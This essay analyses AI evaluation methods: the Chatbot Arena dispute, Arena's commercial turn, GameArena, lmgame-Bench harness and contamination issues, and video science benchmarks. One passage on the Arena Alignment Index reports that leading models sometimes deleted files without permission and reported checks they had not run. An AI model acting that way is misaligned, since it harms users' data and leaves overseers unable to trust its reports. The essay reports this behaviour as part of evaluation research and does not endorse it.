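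Some of the other disagreements are easier to settle. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy, but LMSYS had published rules for it in March 2024. Those rules did not mention testing many versions at once, and Arena promised to update them to cover it. For open models, Singh and colleagues gave a figure of about 9 percent and Arena gave 40.9 percent, mostly because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the critics' total to 38.6 percent.

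Arena and its critics still disagree about whether all developers had an equal chance. Arena said that any developer could submit as many models as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. Singh and colleagues replied, in effect, that this was of little use to developers who did not know about it, and said they had learned of the practice only by asking. Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to give users a better experience. The critics wanted it to return to the method in its 2024 paper, which chose pairs of models by how much a vote would reduce uncertainty.

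Arena was right that the training experiment used a fixed test and a model judge, so it did not show that training on Arena data raises a model's score on the live site. Later evidence from Arena makes that effect more plausible. In October 2026, its researchers reported that an image generator trained on five million Arena votes, together with written scoring criteria, reached second place on Arena's live ranking of image generators. This result concerns images rather than chat, and the generator may have ranked high because its images got better, but the votes evidently help a model climb at least one Arena ranking.

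### Zhang's position

Zhang co-wrote the 2024 paper whose sampling method the critics wanted restored, and LMArena listed him as an adviser when the reply came out. The reply has no named author, and there is no basis for crediting it to him. Three other people, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, founded the company that took over the Arena in 2025. Zhang does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute or on the move to a company, so his support for open data in 2023 is weak evidence of his views on either.

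### What Arena sells and measures now

Under the 2024 policy, Arena was funded entirely by unconditional gifts. In September 2025, it began selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had brought it to $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). This gives it far more secure funding than it had in 2023, but also a financial interest in keeping the companies it judges as customers. It has continued to publish some of its methods and data, including its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards.

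By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes, but it no longer relies on votes alone. A ranking it launched in July weights factual accuracy at 25 percent and human preference at 75 percent by default. The ranking uses labels for more than two million claims that models made in conversation. For agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, Arena replaced paired votes with a method it calls causal tracing, based on records of people using agents for their own work.

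The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 such sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run. A voter comparing two finished answers could easily miss this behavior.

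## Games as tests with a score that can be checked

In December 2024, nine months after the Arena paper, Zhang co-authored *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which criticises Chatbot Arena. *GameArena* first repeats the familiar complaint that fixed tests leak and soon become too easy to separate the best models. It then criticises the Arena because votes reflect more than reasoning. Style sways voters, as the Arena team had found, and nobody controls which skill a visitor's prompt tests.

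Zhang is the last of seven authors and one of two corresponding authors. Ion Stoica, who later co-founded the Arena company, also co-wrote the paper. They objected to using votes to measure reasoning, but this doesn't rule out using votes to measure what users like.

### Three games against people

GameArena has people play against a model. In Akinator, a person thinks of an object and the model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it. This tests deduction, since each answer rules out some objects. In Taboo, the person has a secret word and tries to make the model say it, while the model tries to guess the word without saying it by accident. This tests abduction, or finding the most likely explanation for incomplete clues. In Bluffing, the person makes a claim, such as having been to space, and the model asks up to five questions before deciding whether the claim is true. Hu and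 colleagues class this as induction, because the model draws a conclusion from observations that may be false.

The simplest score is how often the model wins and in how many rounds. For a closer look, the researchers took each finished game, restored the conversation up to a given turn, and asked the model which objects it was considering. They then calculated how often the right object was on the list and how early it appeared. They also measured how evenly each Akinator question divided the list:

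disparity ratio = |number of "yes" objects − number of "no" objects| / number of objects on the list

A question that splits ten objects five and five gets the ideal score of 0, and one that splits them nine and one scores 0.8. The five models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62, roughly an eight-to-two split, so none asked very efficient questions. The paper treats the lists as the model's hidden thoughts, but they are new answers written after the game and may not match what the model was doing during play.

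Paid crowd workers played 2,240 sessions between July and September 2024. The models won the following shares of their games:

| Model | Akinator | Taboo | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 67% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 62% | 44% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | 66% | 0% |

Most of the gaps among the first four models are smaller than the variation between the five system prompts. Mistral often failed to commit to a guess within the allowed rounds. After the last round of Bluffing, its estimates were on average 1.53 steps from the truth on a five-step scale, almost as close as Claude's 1.47, yet it won no games. A win rate therefore mixes reasoning with rule-following, which is a milder version of the fault that the paper finds in votes.

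Hu and colleagues acknowledge a different flaw in Taboo, which is that a model can win by refusing to answer. Wins, which anyone can check, were a worse measure than the models' lists of likely words. Ranking the models by wins gave a correlation of −0.2 with GPQA, a fixed test of graduate-level science, while ranking them by their lists gave 0.8.

The paper also reports that GameArena's rankings agreed more with reasoning tests than with Chatbot Arena. For deduction in Akinator, the correlation was 0.8 with the reasoning tests and 0.6 with Chatbot Arena. But five models make only ten pairs, and the order of a single pair accounts for the difference.

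Hu and colleagues had a stronger case on engagement. In one week, 86.9 percent of GameArena sessions produced usable data, while only 4 percent of Chatbot Arena conversations ended in a vote. When 100 people tried both, over 70 percent liked the games and 45 percent liked voting. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the games, because GameArena's players were paid and Chatbot Arena's usual visitors come with their own questions.

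### Letting the game keep score

GameArena needed a person for every session, but the lab's next tests had models play video games alone. In February 2025 it ran several models on Super Mario Bros. in real time. The game kept running while a model worked out its next move, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse than quicker ones.

The lab removed that handicap in *lmgame-Bench*, a set of six games that it released in May 2025 with results for 13 models. Hu, Huo and colleagues explain in the project's slides, *Lmgame Bench*, that they pause Mario until the model replies. Reasoning models then took the top places, led by OpenAI's o3 and o1. The table gives o3's scores with and without a harness, the software that describes the game to the model and keeps a memory for it.

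| Game | Score | Random play | o3 alone | o3 with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Boxes pushed onto targets before the first deadlock | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Distance covered before losing three lives | 987 | 1,955 | 3,445 |
| Tetris | One point per piece placed, ten per line cleared | 10 | 31 | 42 |
| 2048 | 10 × log₂ of the total value of merged tiles | 100 | 128 | 128 |
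| Candy Crush | Candies cleared in 50 moves | 117 | 106 | 647 |
| Ace Attorney | Correct decisions before five mistakes | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which one bad push can trap a box for good. In Ace Attorney, the player is a defence lawyer who has to find contradictions in testimony. The 2048 score uses a logarithm, which compresses large differences, so o3's 28-point lead over random play means it merged nearly seven times as much.

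These rankings date from spring 2025, and newer models have since replaced every model in them. The project's team, lmgame, added GPT-5 to its public leaderboard that September.

### What the harness measures

With the harness, 86.7 percent of the results beat random play, compared with 60 percent without it. The average score rose in all six games, and the rise was statistically significant in all but Mario. The paper calls these comparisons preliminary because the samples are tiny.

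The harness has a perception module that turns the picture into text, such as "Box at (2,3)". For the four grid games, it takes this information directly from the game's data. A memory module supplies recent moves and a short reflection on what went wrong. A third setting turns extended reasoning on or off.

A harnessed score depends partly on the software. The ICLR version of *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this well by switching the modules separately to find out which skill a model lacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed one box in Sokoban from screenshots and six when it received the board as text, so its main difficulty had been seeing the board. In 2048, GPT-4o scored 70 alone, well below random play. It scored 73 with the text board and 107 with memory. The software does not play the game by itself, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick placed no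 boxes in Sokoban even with the full harness.

But the choice of harness can change which model wins. In Ace Attorney, Gemini 2.5 Pro made eight correct decisions without the harness and seven with it, while o1 went from three to 16. These were single runs, so chance may account for some of the reversal. Another problem is that the harness uses o3 to write the reflections for every model and to describe the screen in Mario and Ace Attorney. Every harnessed score in those games therefore depends partly on o3, which was also the leading model.

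*Research Notes*, an account of running three models on Pokémon Red, also reports that success depends heavily on the software around the model. The lmgame team publishes one leaderboard without the harness and another with it, which seems the right response. The team also invites outside developers to enter their own agents, and such a contest compares software as much as models.

Even when every model is given identical software, models differ in how well they use it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a test in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and keep notes. The software normally condenses a model's history once it reaches 250,000 tokens. Epoch AI makes an exception for the Claude Fable models, the only ones it found to benefit much from a longer history. In July 2026 it reported little evidence that models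 learned from one game to the next. If this holds more widely, the reflections in lmgame-Bench gave models lessons from experience that they are still poor at drawing for themselves.

### Memory or skill

A famous game, like a famous exam, may be in a model's training data. The lmgame researchers thought this unlikely to matter for Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, because these games have too many possible positions to memorise. But Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) warn in *Cards Against Contamination* that contamination also affects two-player tests built on popular games.

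For Mario, the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to restore the order, 15 times each. The best model, o3, was 31 percent accurate, compared with 9 percent for guessing. Models that did better at this task also tended to rank higher in the benchmark, but the correlation of 0.71 was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that memory of the images was not a major factor.

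That conclusion is too firm for the data. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to count as significant, so the check could easily miss a real effect. It could also give a false positive, because a model that understands how scenery scrolls could order the frames without having seen them. A second check is more reassuring, because when models described the level from memory, their descriptions resembled the real one less than a description of the next level did.

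Ace Attorney was a clearer case. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then used a program to measure how close the results were in meaning to fan transcripts. Models that came closer to the transcripts tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.77.

They then replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", rephrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and required a reason for each action. Among the six models they tested both ways, the correlation between similarity and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant. The slides describe this as a reduction in the effects of memorisation, which is more accurate than the paper's claim that the correlation "disappears", because 0.62 is still sizeable and six models are too few to rule out a lasting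 effect. Yang and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that rewording a leaked question does little to stop a model from benefiting from it.

As further support, the paper reports that the new ranking matched the quality of the models' reasoning, as judged by o3, one of the six models ranked.

### Prompts, chance and cost

Prompt wording also affects the scores. When two graduate students each wrote a prompt for 2048, o4-mini averaged 4,432 raw points with one and 3,680 with the other. To reduce this effect, the lab used DSPy, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version with the best average score across models. Starting from the students' prompts, DSPy produced two new ones that narrowed o4-mini's gap from 752 points to 469. Across the three models tested, the gaps shrank by 34 to 64 percent. However, each average covers only three games, and o4-mini's scores varied by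 roughly 700 to 1,100 points from game to game, so luck could explain much of the change.

Hu and colleagues admit that chance remains a serious problem in Mario. GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 with the harness, with a standard deviation of 1,778, so the record score of 3,445, from a single run by o3, was within one standard deviation of GPT-4.1's average. Mario also tests a rather peculiar skill, because a model chooses how many frames to hold a jump and sees one picture when the action is over. Hu and colleagues found that models could describe the right plan for clearing a pipe and still misjudge the length of the jump.

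They also admit that the tests are expensive, because reasoning models write long and repetitive chains of thought at every turn. Because of the cost, most results for o1 and o3, and all the results for Ace Attorney, come from one run.

Setting the right difficulty is also hard. The team tried Pokémon Red and concluded that the battles were too easy and navigating from raw images was too hard, which leaves little room to tell models apart.

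### Whether game skill predicts anything else

In 2023, Zhang and his co-authors objected that exams do not resemble what people ask of a chatbot. The same objection applies to games, since few people ask a chatbot to push boxes around a warehouse. The case for games is that they require skills that useful agents need, such as planning over many steps, and that the rules determine a score without a human or model judge.

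To test the link, the researchers ranked eight models on 20 established tests and compared those rankings with the games. Rankings on Sokoban correlated with those on mathematics and coding tests, and rankings on Ace Attorney with those on language tests. The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five groups of tests. The prediction fitted Sokoban well, with a correlation of 0.93, but was poor for Mario and 2048, at 0.30 and 0.25. Even the good fit is weak evidence, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. The 20 tests are also mostly exams and puzzles, so agreement with them is little evidence of how well a model would do at real work.

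The lab trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris, rewarding it for success and penalizing it slightly for each action. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), shown as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
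| GSM8K (mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (finding and buying a product) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on one game helped with the other and with planning, had no effect on mathematics, and was followed by worse results on database queries. The improvement on WebShop is the most interesting because online shopping is a practical task. But the paper's appendix shows that scores depend heavily on format. In these tests, the model had to write out its thinking before each action. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 37.9 on WebShop, about twice the Sokoban-trained model's score with it.

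In their slides, Hu and colleagues address the objection that the model had merely learned the format. They reply, correctly, that the trained model beat the untrained one in both formats on Blocksworld (29.5 against 9.0 and 12.8). This result supports some real transfer in planning, but it does not answer the objection for most of the WebShop gain. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions transfer from training.

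A better argument for games may be that they test whether a model can finish what it starts. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gives agents winning endgames in xiangqi (Chinese chess) and requires them to reach checkmate against a computer opponent. It concludes that choosing better single moves is probably not enough to win, because an agent must also anticipate the replies. A test made of separate questions would miss that weakness, which matters for any long task.

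### Back to judges for video

The lab also uses methods other than games. In December 2025 it released a test of video generators. *Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench* (Hu, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 200 prompts about physics and chemistry experiments. Forty of these are rewordings of other prompts in the set, with a starting image added. In one prompt, a balloon containing a little water is brought near a candle. The balloon should not burst at once because the water absorbs heat, so a model that has only learned that balloons burst near flames will get it wrong.

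Experts rated videos from seven models on a four-point scale. Sora-2, the best, averaged 3.71 for smoothness and 2.56 for showing the right outcome. Veo-3 averaged 3.42 and 2.35.

Because expert ratings are slow to collect, the researchers also built a model judge. A language model first writes a checklist for the experiment from its known correct outcome. Other programs track the objects in the video, and GPT-5 pro then grades the video and must cite specific frames for each deduction. This builds on the 2023 remedy of giving a judge a reference answer. The judge's ranking agreed with the experts' on 20 of the 21 pairs of models, while LMArena's vote-based ranking agreed on 16.

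Hao AI Lab's blog attributes the difference to voters who put looks ahead of correctness, and also notes that most Arena prompts show everyday scenes. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, because Arena voters judged different videos. The new test also loses some of the advantages of the lab's game-based tests, since its prompts are fixed and public and its score again depends on a judge's opinion.

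Newer video models have the same weakness. *Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Hao Zhang did not co-author, tested 16 of them and found that scores for visual quality were close together while scientific correctness varied widely. *SciWorldBench* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) used pairs of experiments that differ in one condition and should end differently. Its model judge assesses each video without being told the condition or the correct outcome, so a plausible-looking video of the wrong result earns no credit for matching the prompt. The ten models tested could not apply the science reliably.
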